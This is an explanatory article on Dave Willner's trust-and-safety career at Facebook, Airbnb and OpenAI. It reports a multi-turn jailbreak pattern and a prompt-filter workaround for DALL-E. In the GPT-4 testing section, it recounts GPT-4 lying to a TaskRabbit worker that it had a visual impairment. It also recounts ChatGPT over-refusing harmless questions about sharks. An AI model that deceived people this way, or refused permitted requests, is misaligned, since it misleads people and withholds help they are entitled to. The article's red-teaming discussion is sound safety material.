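# Dave Willner as OpenAI's head of trust and safety, 2022–2023

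## What did Dave Willner do before OpenAI?

Before joining OpenAI, Dave Willner spent more than a decade writing and enforcing rules for internet companies, mainly Facebook and Airbnb. He became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety in February 2022 and held the post until July 2023. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, ChatGPT and the language model GPT-4 in that time, so his team had to decide what the public could do with these systems when nobody had much experience of running them.

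### How a content policy becomes a decision

Trust and safety is the part of a technology company that writes rules for how people may use its product, detects violations and acts on them. These rules, called the content policy, usually have a short public version and a far more detailed one for the people who apply them. At Facebook the internal version came first, and the public Community Standards grew partly out of it.

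Content moderation means deciding whether a post, photo or video breaks a company's policy, and acting on the decision. In a large company, a post generally joins a queue after a user reports it or software flags it. A moderator, who often works for an outside contractor, compares it with the policy and chooses an outcome. If the policy does not settle the case, the moderator passes it to more senior staff, who may amend the rules so that the next moderator can handle a similar post alone. Vice's *The Impossible Job*, a 2018 investigation of Facebook's system, reported that about 7,500 moderators handled more than ten million posts a week, with a target error rate below one percent. At that volume, a one percent error rate would mean about 100,000 wrong decisions a week.

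Willner separates the values behind a policy from the task of classification, or sorting items into categories such as "allowed" and "not allowed". He explained the distinction in a talk at Harvard in March 2024, and Iyer (2024) published a lightly edited version in *Transcript*. One of his examples was the controversy over breastfeeding photos on Facebook in 2009 and 2010. For Willner, the hard part was getting a large group of reviewers to tell breastfeeding from other nudity consistently. He did not find the question of whether a mother should be able to post such a photo very interesting as a matter of policy.

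Companies hand some of this sorting to a classifier, a program that engineers traditionally train on thousands of examples labelled by people. The program learns to predict which label a moderator would have chosen. This saves people a lot of work, but the program also picks up the moderators' habits and mistakes. When the policy changes, the company has to retrain its moderators, wait while they label new examples, and then retrain the classifier. Willner said in the talk that this is why automated systems often don't match the policy they are supposed to enforce.

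### Writing Facebook's rules

Willner studied anthropology at Bowdoin College, according to The Org's *Dave Willner*, and joined Facebook in 2008, when it had about 100 million users. He started in a junior job, helping users reset their passwords, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*, a short biography. The New Republic's *The Delete Squad*, a 2013 profile, describes him working night shifts in the help center, answering emails about the photo uploader. Within a year he had moved to content policy, which he headed from 2010 until he left in 2013.

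The rules Willner found at Facebook fitted on one page. He told Vice that the page instructed moderators to take down anything that made them uncomfortable, and summed it up as "Hitler is bad and so is not wearing pants." The New Republic, however, says Facebook had no rules on the books for speech. Both accounts could be true if the magazine meant published rules, since Facebook had not yet issued any.

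A page of guidance based on gut feeling made some sense at first, because Facebook had begun as a college site and most of its early moderators were recent students in Palo Alto who could guess fairly well what other students would find offensive. By 2009 those conditions were disappearing. Twelve people were moderating for more than 120 million users, many in countries the staff knew little about, and Facebook had begun to send moderation work to Dublin and then to Hyderabad in India.

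Willner decided to write proper rules himself. Having just left college, he first modeled them on university anti-harassment codes. These prohibit speech that creates a "hostile environment", a phrase that proved useless to someone ruling on thousands of items a day. He also considered two legal tests. One, from the American free-speech tradition, was whether a speaker intends to incite imminent violence and is likely to succeed. The other, from European group-libel laws, was whether the speech lowers a protected group's standing in society. He rejected both because, as The New Republic explained, a 22-year-old reviewer in Dublin or Hyderabad with about 20 seconds per item could not determine the speaker's intent or the social consequences.

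Willner wanted a rule that a reviewer could apply using only the reported post and the form that came with it. That meant replacing judgments with observable features. He later compared the work to technical writing, explaining that a company cannot tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, because they will disagree about ugliness, but it can tell them to delete photos of orange hats. His first full draft, from 2009, was about 15,000 words long. Jud Hoffman, a lawyer who joined as global policy manager, then worked with him to turn the draft into operating rules and produce a public version.

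Facebook applied the method to hate speech, a difficult concept, by banning attacks on groups of people defined by listed characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. It allowed attacks on institutions, beliefs and leaders. Reviewers therefore had to remove "I hate Muslims" but could leave up "I hate Islam". They didn't need to know who wrote the sentence, why, or who might read it. Hoffman described a similar approach to threats in 2012. Moderators were to look for a time, place, method and target, and remove a post if it specified any three of the four.

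Facebook hired an outside firm to write a manual for moderators, and the manual leaked. Bloggers ridiculed its fine distinctions about bodily fluids and tight clothing. More seriously, the manual appeared to ban all attacks on Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, worldwide, although only Turkish law forbids them. Facebook dismissed the firm, and Willner went back to removing subjective judgments from the rules.

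Literal rules also tend to produce results that nobody would have chosen. Until a change that Vice described in 2018, Facebook's policy protected "women" from attack but not "women drivers", because drivers were not a protected group. Willner had left five years earlier, but Vice reported that Facebook had only slightly altered many of the policies he helped draft. Sarah T. Roberts, a scholar of commercial moderation at UCLA, told Vice that Facebook had drawn "100,000 lines in the sand we just can't see", and contrasted this with a system that states strong values openly and builds them into the whole product. MySpace, an older social network, came closer to that in 2009, when it banned Holocaust denial and gave moderators wide latitude to delete it.

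### How often moderators disagreed

Willner told people who preferred human judgment that Facebook had tried it. When the company gave two moderators the same content without showing either one the other's answer, they often disagreed. "If you can't ensure consistency, Facebook functionally has no policy," he told Vice.

His most striking example of people disagreeing concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where one might expect agreement to be easiest. Facebook was helping to build the databases for PhotoDNA, a tool that recognises copies of known abuse images, and needed to sort the images reliably. It asked twelve full-time employees to divide a set of material into what they would and would not report, without talking to each other. Willner described them as graduates of places like Stanford and Harvard, and they had a year's experience of reporting such material to the National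 Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for these reports. They agreed about 40% of the time.

The 40% figure probably means that all twelve reviewers gave the same answer on about 40% of the items. If there were only two options, it cannot be the average rate at which any two reviewers matched, because about 45% of the possible pairs agree even when twelve people split six against six. Unanimity on 40% of items would be a less damning result for the individual reviewers. If each of them independently picked the right answer 93% of the time, all twelve would be right together on only about 40% of items. It would still have been a serious problem for Facebook, because in practice a single reviewer decides a case, and on most of the material the outcome could have depended on which reviewer it was. Willner was recalling the exercise more than a decade later and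 gave no further detail about the material or the scoring.

Another of his examples involves unclear wording. When Facebook first sent nudity moderation to contractors in India, the rules listed particular things to remove and then added anything else that was "sexually explicit". The contractors immediately began to take down photos of people kissing and holding hands, which they understood the phrase to cover. The rule writers in California hadn't defined it because they had assumed everybody would interpret it the same way.

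Each page added to Willner's rulebook might remove an ambiguity like the one over kissing, but it also made moderators less likely to remember the rest. He said at Harvard that a policy writer can expect moderators to use perhaps five or six pages, because people making a thousand decisions a day cannot keep consulting a long document, especially one that keeps changing. They read it, form an approximate idea of it and work from that. His 2009 draft was several times longer than six pages, and Facebook's internal rules later passed eighty. His later argument that people are bad at classification came from this experience.

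### What he thought Facebook should leave up

Both Willner's rules and his public statements about them favored leaving speech alone. In June 2009 a graphic video of the killing of Neda Agha-Soltan, a protester in Iran, spread across Facebook, and the company kept it up. Willner told Vice that the decision had made clear to him what the site was for: "It's not 'I had eggs today,' it's the hard stuff."

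The same year, Facebook resisted public pressure to remove Holocaust denial. Former employees who spoke to Vice anonymously attributed this to an engineering mindset, a wish for general rules that would not bend to strong feelings about a particular case. It is uncertain how far Willner shaped the company's position, but he was certainly among those who had to apply it. NDTV's *Facebook Wrestles with Free Speech and Civility*, a New York Times report from December 2010, describes him as a member of Facebook's "hate and harassment team", which removed content that was illegal or broke the terms of service.

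His part in a later case is clearer. In September 2012 governments and protesters objected to *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Muhammad video that many people initially blamed for deadly riots in Libya. Willner and his colleagues distinguished between attacks on a faith and attacks on its followers. They watched the video, found that nobody in it explicitly denigrated Muslims as people, and left it up. The New Republic thought they had judged better than the Obama administration, which had asked YouTube to reconsider keeping the video. The magazine also observed that such rules are themselves biased, since they tend to apply the manners of an American workplace to the entire internet. A viewer in Cairo who regarded an insult to Muhammad as an insult to all Muslims would not have seen the distinction as neutral.

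Willner did not think this tolerance should depend on who was speaking. After the 2016 American election, Facebook began to weigh the newsworthiness of political speech against the harm it might do, which in practice let politicians say things that would have got other users' posts removed. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, defended this approach in September 2019 in *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech*. He argued that political speech in mature democracies with a free press is "already arguably the most scrutinized speech there is", and also appealed to free expression and respect for the democratic process. The idea is that voters and journalists can judge a politician's words for themselves and that a private company should not do it for them.

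That same year Willner, who by then worked at Airbnb, publicly broke with his former employer in an essay against the exemption. The exemption does fit poorly with the system he had helped to build. Under the 2009 rules, reviewers considered only the content. A newsworthiness test also requires them to consider who is speaking and how much the public needs to hear it, which are the open-ended judgments Willner had spent years removing. Clegg's argument is also weaker for hate speech than for disputed facts, since press scrutiny may correct a false claim but does little for the people a politician has just abused. Facebook eventually moved toward Willner's position. In June 2021, according to Political Wire's *Facebook to End Exception Made for Politicians* (2021), which relayed a Washington Post report, the company planned to drop newsworthiness from the test and stop giving politicians an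 automatic pass on hate speech.

### Airbnb and the route to OpenAI

After Facebook, Willner consulted for several startups. In 2015 he joined Airbnb to build its Community Policy team, which developed the company's community standards. He also took charge of quality and training for the wider trust operation, which may have mattered as much as the policy work. In such operations, training staff teach reviewers the rules and quality staff check their decisions, so Willner was responsible for both the rules and how reviewers applied them.

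Willner's public comments about those years are mostly about staff turnover. He said at Harvard that people in Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams stayed for about nine months on average, because the work was draining and badly paid and people with better options left. At that rate, a team of 300 has to hire about 400 people a year to stay the same size. The average reviewer also left before reaching the one year of experience that Facebook's twelve CSAM reviewers had when they failed to agree. Every policy change had to be taught to a workforce where many people were still learning the previous version.

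Willner left Airbnb in 2021. The Org also lists him as head of trust and safety at Otter, a childcare startup, but gives no dates, and the Stanford biography omits the job. He most likely held it in the short interval between Airbnb and the OpenAI post. He began at OpenAI as a consultant and became its first head of trust and safety in February 2022.

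## What did Willner's team do at OpenAI?

Willner's team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's models, looked for people who broke them and decided how to respond. It shared the work of making the models safe with researchers, who trained the models to refuse requests and built the software that flagged bad content. Willner discussed some of this in his 2024 Harvard talk, *moderating AI and moderating with AI*, and in *GPT4*, a 2023 episode of the Integrity Institute's podcast. He was joined on the podcast by Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of the published detail comes from OpenAI papers and posts by other people, so Willner's own part is often hard to identify.

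### What OpenAI had in place when he arrived

A few weeks after Willner took the post, OpenAI described its approach in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). He was not one of its eight authors, and they did not thank him. Most of what it covers happened before he started, so it is a fair guide to what he inherited.

Since June 2020 OpenAI had offered its models through an API, which lets outside developers build them into their own products. The company tried new models on a small group of users first, reviewed what developers planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. It had also built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

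OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware. It caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, the language model it then offered, but many had other aims, such as writing spam for dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also set an early cap on the length of what the model could write, because past influence campaigns had relied on long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the cap made little difference to how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content could be the bigger danger.

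OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Willner had worked on this kind of problem at Facebook and Airbnb. OpenAI had also recently ended the waiting list for its API, so that people in supported countries could sign up quickly. Because it now checked users less before giving them access, it had to rely more on catching misuse afterwards.

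Few people were available to do this work. Rosie Campbell, who joined when OpenAI had about 200 staff, worked on user policies, monitoring and incident response. She recalled in Knowledge Distillation's podcast interview *Inside OpenAI's trust and safety operation* doing so many different jobs that she "constantly felt underwater".

### DALL-E 2 and the problem of new images

TechCrunch reported in July 2023 that OpenAI first brought Willner in to help prevent misuse of DALL-E, including its use to make CSAM. This fits the timeline, since Willner was a consultant to the company before February 2022 and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 that April.

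He had worked on CSAM at Facebook, but image generators present a different problem because tools like PhotoDNA find only copies of known images. A generator produces images that no database contains, so the company running it has to prevent them from being made or judge each one on its content.

OpenAI did some of this before training, by removing explicit sexual and violent images from the data. During the preview it told users to keep their images "G-rated" and filtered their text prompts and uploaded images. Pamela Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI explained in *DALL-E 2 Preview Risks and Limitations* (2022) that users might get around the text filter by asking for something that looks like the forbidden thing, such as ketchup in place of blood. The text filter therefore could not fully enforce the rules on images.

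The team's work was sometimes urgent. In Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, podcast co-host Sahar Massachi gave the example of DALL-E launching that day and somebody having to moderate it immediately so that it didn't show penises. He seems to be paraphrasing what the guests told him.

Controls like these depend on the company running the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-source image model can leave the filters out. Willner said in 2024 that such models could produce large amounts of CSAM and were very hard to control. He thought regulators had paid too much attention to long-term dangers and too little to this one, which almost everybody already agreed was harmful.

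### How OpenAI built its moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the best technical account of OpenAI's moderation in this period. All eight authors worked at OpenAI. Willner is neither an author nor in the acknowledgments, so the paper is evidence of what his colleagues built. Their software scores text for each of eight categories of unwanted content. OpenAI also made it available to outside developers.

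They began by defining five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three had levels of severity. Under hate, for example, a call for violence against a group was the most serious level, and a derogatory stereotype ranked below it. A neutral mention of a group was acceptable, and so was quoting a hateful remark to comment on it. The researchers found that vague instructions made labellers rely on their own judgment, which produced inconsistent data that confused the model. Willner had come to the same conclusion at Facebook thirteen years earlier. The researchers held regular sessions to go over disputed cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

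Unwanted content was also very rare. Only 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled contained hateful threats, so a labeller would need to read almost 600,000 random prompts to find a hundred examples. The team avoided this by using a method called active learning. An early version of the classifier scored a large batch of real traffic, and people then labelled a mix of random items, items scored as likely to break a rule, and items whose scores were the most uncertain. The team trained a new version on the results and repeated the process. About 40% of the items chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of items chosen at random.

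Harmful content was rare, which made it hard to check the labellers too. About 97% of the random sample was harmless, so a labeller who marked everything as harmless would have been right just as often. Markov and colleagues therefore audited each category separately. They took ten items that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the model had rated as probable violations, and compared the labellers' decisions with an auditor's.

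Training on data from OpenAI's own users greatly improved the classifier. The researchers measured performance with a score that reflects both how many flagged items break the rules and how many violations the classifier catches; a perfect score is 1. On self-harm in real traffic, a version trained only on public data scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to only 0.086, and adding another 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.621. OpenAI could not have bought or downloaded a good self-harm classifier for its products, because the examples needed to train one were in its users' prompts.

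The team also compared its classifier with Perspective, Google's tool for scoring online comments. On a public test set labelled according to OpenAI's definitions, OpenAI's classifier did clearly better, scoring 0.74 on violence to Perspective's 0.52. On a set of comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, Google's tool scored higher in four of the five categories. The researchers took this as evidence that a classifier's training labels need to match the policy it will be used to enforce. It also means that neither result shows which tool was better in general.

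The classifier had weaknesses that mattered for a product used around the world. Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English, and the team had not properly tested it in those languages. The word "gay" could raise a text's hate score, and "her" could raise its sexual score. People could also make it misclassify text by putting spaces between the letters of an offensive word.

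A classifier of this kind needs new labels whenever the policy changes, the delay Willner had complained of on social networks. In August 2022, he got access to GPT-4 inside OpenAI and tested it as a moderator to try to avoid that delay. Weng, Goel and Vallone later thanked him and Markov for their help with *Using GPT-4 for content moderation*, OpenAI's published account of the method.

### Why ChatGPT would not talk about sharks

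OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A company can control a chatbot by training the model to refuse certain requests, checking the user's prompt before the model answers, or checking the answer before the user sees it. The two checks are ordinary content moderation, done outside the model, and can use classifiers like Markov's.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a model to refuse. People rate the model's answers using the company's written instructions about what makes an answer good or bad, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they rated highly. The model learns from these ratings much as Facebook's classifiers learned from moderators' decisions, so Willner thought AI companies had taken on social media's old problem. If the raters apply the instructions inconsistently, or if the examples cover too narrow a range of cases,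 the model learns something different from what the policy writer meant.

As an example, Willner said that ChatGPT would not give people facts about sharks when it launched. OpenAI had taught it to avoid violence, meaning that it should not help anyone plan violence or describe violence graphically. A person reading those two rules would see that neither forbids answering a question about what sharks eat, but the model had learned a rougher idea of violence that apparently included animals that bite. Willner said OpenAI had "wildly over rotated", and joked that bears were off limits too.

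He did not explain exactly how the training produced this result, but Markov and colleagues traced the cause of a similar mistake in their classifier, which marked the harmless words "all immigrants" as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, so the classifier had probably learned to treat the phrase itself as a sign of hate. It had the same problem with the word "black" and gave high hate scores to sentences like "I hate black cats!" The researchers wrote pairs of examples from the same template, with a group of people in one and an object, such as a black blanket, in the other. These taught the classifier to count an insult and the name of a group as hate only when they appeared together, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

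A similar repair for sharks would need examples of acceptable answers about dangerous animals, and then more for topics such as surgery, military history and crime novels. OpenAI could also relax the training on violence in general, but the model might then help somebody who was planning an attack. The podcast guests discussed why T&S, short for trust and safety, sometimes stands for "Tradeoffs and Sadness". Massachi thought OpenAI's alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as people intend, were doing much the same kind of work as Willner's team.

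### Testing GPT-4

OpenAI worked on GPT-4 and its release plan from early August 2022 until it launched the model in March 2023. It spent part of that time red-teaming the model, which means deliberately trying to make it produce what it should not. OpenAI brought in outside specialists because its own staff could not judge, for example, how useful an answer about weapons would be to someone who knew the field.

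Nathan Labenz, one of the outside testers, used an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI had trained it to refuse requests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he recalled that the model answered when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. Any refusals in the public version therefore came from OpenAI's later work, and the testers had to find out how easily a user could undo it.

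Willner thought this was very different from testing a social network. People also try to get around Facebook's rules, but there the post already exists and the system only has to recognise it. With a chatbot, the tester is trying to "convince slash bully a robot" into producing the content, and can keep trying over many messages. One message might set up a story, the next might give a character some expertise, and a third might ask what the character would do. Each could look harmless to a moderator who saw it alone, so a filter that checks messages one at a time will miss some of these attacks, however accurate it is.

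Willner thought the conversation with the model was new, but that AI companies could still use social networks' rules and much of their experience. Social networks had been dealing with billions of uploaded pictures for years, and an image generator can only make pictures that a person could have made with enough time and Photoshop.

The outside testers worried more about what people would do with GPT-4 after its release. Paul Röttger told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that it was very hard to predict how people would use such models. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard pointed out that traditional red-teaming mostly protects the system being tested. He wanted testing to cover more of GPT-4's possible effects on public institutions and people's trust in each other. Testing a chatbot for bad answers would not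 show the effects of millions of people using its good ones.

Some tests had little to do with content rules. ARC Evals, an outside organisation now called METR, examined whether GPT-4 could do things like copy itself onto the internet. Campbell said that during this work the model needed a person to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It found a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have a visual impairment. Campbell did her own work on testing for dangerous abilities after moving from the API side of the company to its policy research team.

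The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists expert testing and a "model-assisted safety pipeline" among OpenAI's safety measures. OpenAI withheld details of the model's size, data and training method for competitive and safety reasons. It acknowledged that its preparations had reduced the risks without eliminating them, and described the launch as a balance between limiting harm, allowing good uses and learning from what happened. For Willner's team, learning from the launch meant that some of the testing would happen in public, on a product with millions of users.

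### The strain after ChatGPT

OpenAI had expected far less demand for ChatGPT than it got. According to the journalist Karen Hao, the company had about 300 staff and had prepared enough servers for 100,000 users. A million people signed up in five days. They could type anything, and the people who wrote the rules and dealt with abuse had to keep up.

Hao and Charlie Warzel described the effects in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, which The Atlantic published in November 2023. Safety staff wanted to slow down, while the product side wanted to build on the success. The tool for monitoring traffic kept failing, which made abuse harder to understand and stop. Fraud then surged on the API, as people opened accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that came with each. To deal with the fraud, the company moved some of its already small trust and safety staff off other kinds of abuse. Some employees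 struggled with their mental health, and some did not learn that colleagues had been fired until they disappeared from the company's Slack.

Making fraud a priority made sense for safety, because someone who can open a hundred accounts does not need to worry about losing one. Massachi had noticed this way of thinking on the podcast, where the guests talked about text but found it more useful to treat the problem as one of bad behavior and bad actors. But the work that people left to focus on fraud presumably went more slowly without them.

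OpenAI gave a much calmer account of the same months in the system card it published with GPT-4. It said that it used human reviewers and automated systems to find misuse, updated its policies as new risks appeared, and took action against users who repeatedly broke them. The Atlantic, however, reported that safety teams had struggled to automate bans for people who repeatedly abused ChatGPT. The two accounts could both be true if staff were handling many of these cases by hand, which would also help explain why they were so stretched.

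According to *The Saga at OpenAI*, an interview with Hao (Hendrix, 2023), the article drew on conversations with ten current and former employees. It came out during the crisis over the firing of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when people inside the company had strong reasons to favor one version of its history. Hao described a split between those who saw ChatGPT as a commercial triumph and those who took it as proof that the company should slow down. That disagreement could affect someone's view of whether GPT-4 was ready, but it is less likely to have produced the story about moving staff to fraud, which is specific and fits Campbell's memory of being overwhelmed when the company was smaller.

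In a later safety update, OpenAI listed dedicated moderation models, the use of its own language models to watch for abuse, and a joint disclosure with Microsoft about misuse by state actors. When asked at Harvard whether AI companies had learned the lessons of social media, Willner said that experienced trust and safety people had moved into the field, but that startups such as OpenAI still had to build up their organisations.

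## Why did Willner step down in July 2023, and what was made of the timing?

Willner said he gave up the job because he had to choose between its demands and those of his young children. He announced this on LinkedIn about a week after news broke of a federal investigation of OpenAI, and a day before the White House published safety promises from OpenAI and six other companies. Reporters mentioned both events alongside his departure but did not claim that either caused it.

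### The announcement

TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* and the technology site Neowin date the post to Thursday 20 July 2023. Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) dates it to Friday, probably because of the time difference. The Reuters story, datelined Stockholm, was out by 9:59 a.m. on Friday there, which was 12:59 a.m. in California. If Willner posted from California late on Thursday evening, it was already Friday morning in Sweden.

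Reuters first reported that Willner was leaving the company. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023) carries that version, which appeared before OpenAI had answered questions. Reuters updated the story later that day with a statement from OpenAI. Willner was leaving his full-time job but would advise the company until the end of the year, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would manage his team directly for the time being.

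### The reasons Willner gave

Willner wrote that it had become harder to "keep up my end of the bargain" in the months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI was in "a high-intensity phase" and so were his children, and he realised he would have to put either his job or his children first. He made up his mind after attending TrustCon, a trust and safety conference. He planned to spend more time with his family and to help smaller companies and people early in their careers.

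Willner described the choice as easy and the job as one of the most interesting in the world. He also said that people in his position did not often give such reasons so openly, and hoped his post would help make it normal. Writing for Engadget, Bonk (2023) said of the family explanation, "that's what they always say", but gave Willner credit for backing it up with details.

Willner's explanation is about OpenAI as well as his family. The Atlantic later reported that the company's trust and safety staff were badly overstretched after ChatGPT came out. With more people and better tools, the job might have been easier to combine with raising small children. Willner could therefore have been entirely truthful about his reasons even if OpenAI's staffing of his team contributed to his leaving.

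### The investigation and the White House promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was examining whether OpenAI had engaged in "unfair or deceptive" practices that could harm the public's privacy and security. It asked about false information from ChatGPT, the company's collection of sensitive data, and a bug that had leaked users' private data. The investigation did not mean that the FTC had found OpenAI at fault.

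TheWrap pointed out that Willner's farewell post on LinkedIn did not address the investigation. The omission is weak evidence about his reasons for leaving, because an employee of a company under federal investigation would be unwise to discuss it there, whether or not it influenced the decision to leave.

Bonk came closest to connecting the two, writing that the data leak "certainly seems to fall under the purview of trust and safety". This is doubtful, because Willner's team dealt with misuse by customers, while engineers and security staff would normally handle a bug in the company's own software. ChatGPT's false statements were somewhat closer to the team's work, but correcting them depended largely on the researchers who trained the model.

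On Friday 21 July, the White House announced that seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments. Bonk summarised these as giving independent experts access, flagging risks to society such as bias, sharing safety information with the government, and watermarking AI-generated audio and images. Neowin observed that OpenAI had lost its head of trust and safety just before promising to do more in that area. The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down* called it a "critical time for AI" and mentioned that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was meeting with the White House.

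Under Willner, OpenAI was already doing some of what it promised, such as having outside specialists test GPT-4 before its launch. Willner did not say the promises were too weak, though someone who thought the company was neglecting safety might have found them so. Neowin noted that he raised no problems with the job itself in his post.

The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader* mentioned the investigation, the promises, and a concern at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that large AI models could lead to groupthink in finance. TheWrap added a copyright lawsuit by the comedian Sarah Silverman and two novelists. Neither the concern nor the lawsuit had much to do with Willner's job. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because there was so much legal and political news about OpenAI that summer that reporters could have found something to mention alongside his resignation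 in almost any week.

### Whether he left over safety

There is some reason to suspect that Willner kept a disagreement private. His team was in the middle of the split between safety staff and the product side that The Atlantic later described. He also had good reasons to be polite about OpenAI, since he was going to advise the company for another five months and was inviting people on LinkedIn to contact him about other work.

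But this shows only that he might have had a complaint and a motive for hiding it. None of the reports from July 2023 quotes a colleague who disputed his explanation or names a decision he had opposed. No later statement by Willner about his reasons is known, although he may have said more in an interview that is hard to find. His biography at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, where he became a fellow, gives no reason for his departure.

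Willner was willing to criticise OpenAI's products in public after he left. In the Harvard talk of March 2024, after his advisory period was due to have ended, he made fun of ChatGPT's refusal to discuss sharks. This was much milder than accusing the company of carelessness, but it suggests that he was not entirely avoiding the subject of its mistakes.

Others who left OpenAI were much more direct. Jan Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported his resignation under the headline *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

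David Robinson went further in October 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its policy on severe risks from new models, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He argued in the essay that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). A week later, he repeated that the culture was broken in an NPR interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied to the essay that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

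Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, so he must have arrived around the spring of 2023 and probably overlapped with Willner for a few months. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Willner's team had worked this way with GPT-4, and there is no sign that Willner objected to it.

Both men complained about the pace of work. Robinson described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", and Willner had called the months after ChatGPT a high-intensity phase. Robinson considered this speed dangerous to the public. Willner wrote only about what it meant for his family, which is not enough to count him as an early critic of OpenAI's safety culture.

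Gizmodo's July 2026 timeline of safety departures also leaves Willner out, because it begins with Leike in May 2024. Gizmodo published it after another head of safety had left, and compared the job to being the drummer in Spinal Tap, the spoof rock band that keeps losing its drummers. The timeline evidently didn't exclude people for having worked on moderation, since it includes Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health and had earlier co-written OpenAI's post on moderating content with GPT-4.

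An article that same month in TNW, another technology site, looked back only about two years, not far enough to include Willner's departure. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work) had left. Willner's team dealt with spam, hate speech and child sexual abuse material, and AGI safety was not its main job. The period covered and the focus on AGI explain much of his absence from this coverage, so the absence is poor evidence about why he resigned.

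### Who took over the job

OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted a "technically-skilled lead" to replace Willner. In a longer statement to The Verge, it said the new person would focus on "the design, development, and implementation of systems" for safe use of the technology. That sounds like someone who manages engineers, whereas Willner had spent most of his career writing rules and getting people to apply them consistently.

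This could suggest that OpenAI had become dissatisfied with Willner's approach, but the company may simply have used the vacancy to change the job. Willner himself had been moving in the same direction. He had tested GPT-4 as a moderator in August 2022, and turning that experiment into a system that could check ChatGPT's traffic would take a lot of engineering.

OpenAI apparently never filled the post. On 18 December 2023, The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (2023), by Woo and Palazzolo, reported that the company seemed to have quietly given up its search in the weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive. By then the search had lasted almost five months. Woo and Palazzolo also reported that OpenAI had reorganised its work against disinformation and offensive content as worry grew about the 2024 elections.

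The Verge summarised their report in *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which named the groups as Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. Only Safety Systems, which was responsible for the safe deployment of OpenAI's models, had a job that closely resembled Willner's, although the article makes it sound as if OpenAI had divided his work among all three. Superalignment was doing research on future systems, and OpenAI had announced it before Willner resigned. Preparedness assessed the risks of the most advanced models.

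Safety Systems also had a leader long before OpenAI dropped the search. On 15 August 2023, less than four weeks after Willner's announcement, The Verge's *OpenAI wants GPT-4 to solve the content moderation dilemma* identified Lilian Weng as head of safety systems and quoted her on moderation. Weng, a researcher listed first on OpenAI's post about GPT-4 moderation, had the technical background OpenAI said it was looking for, which may be one reason it stopped looking.

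Other parts of the old job went to several teams. In slides from May 2024 on its preparations for that year's elections, OpenAI (2024) described staff from safety systems, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy working together to investigate abuse. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified about the company's safety teams in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. According to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he listed one team for guardrails and testing, another for the document that sets out how models should behave, and others for investigations. Willner's team had handled both the rules and the investigations.

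The 200 people Kolter counted equal two thirds of OpenAI's entire staff when it launched ChatGPT. Many of them work on risks that Willner's team barely dealt with, so the figure doesn't measure how much the company's effort on ordinary abuse has grown. A larger staff could still have relieved some of the pressure that Willner and his colleagues had been under.

Johannes Heidecke succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024. TNW reported that he left the position in July 2026 and that Saachi Jain was filling in. By August, an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety" in a reply to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded Preparedness and said that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain.

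## What did Willner work on at Stanford and afterwards?

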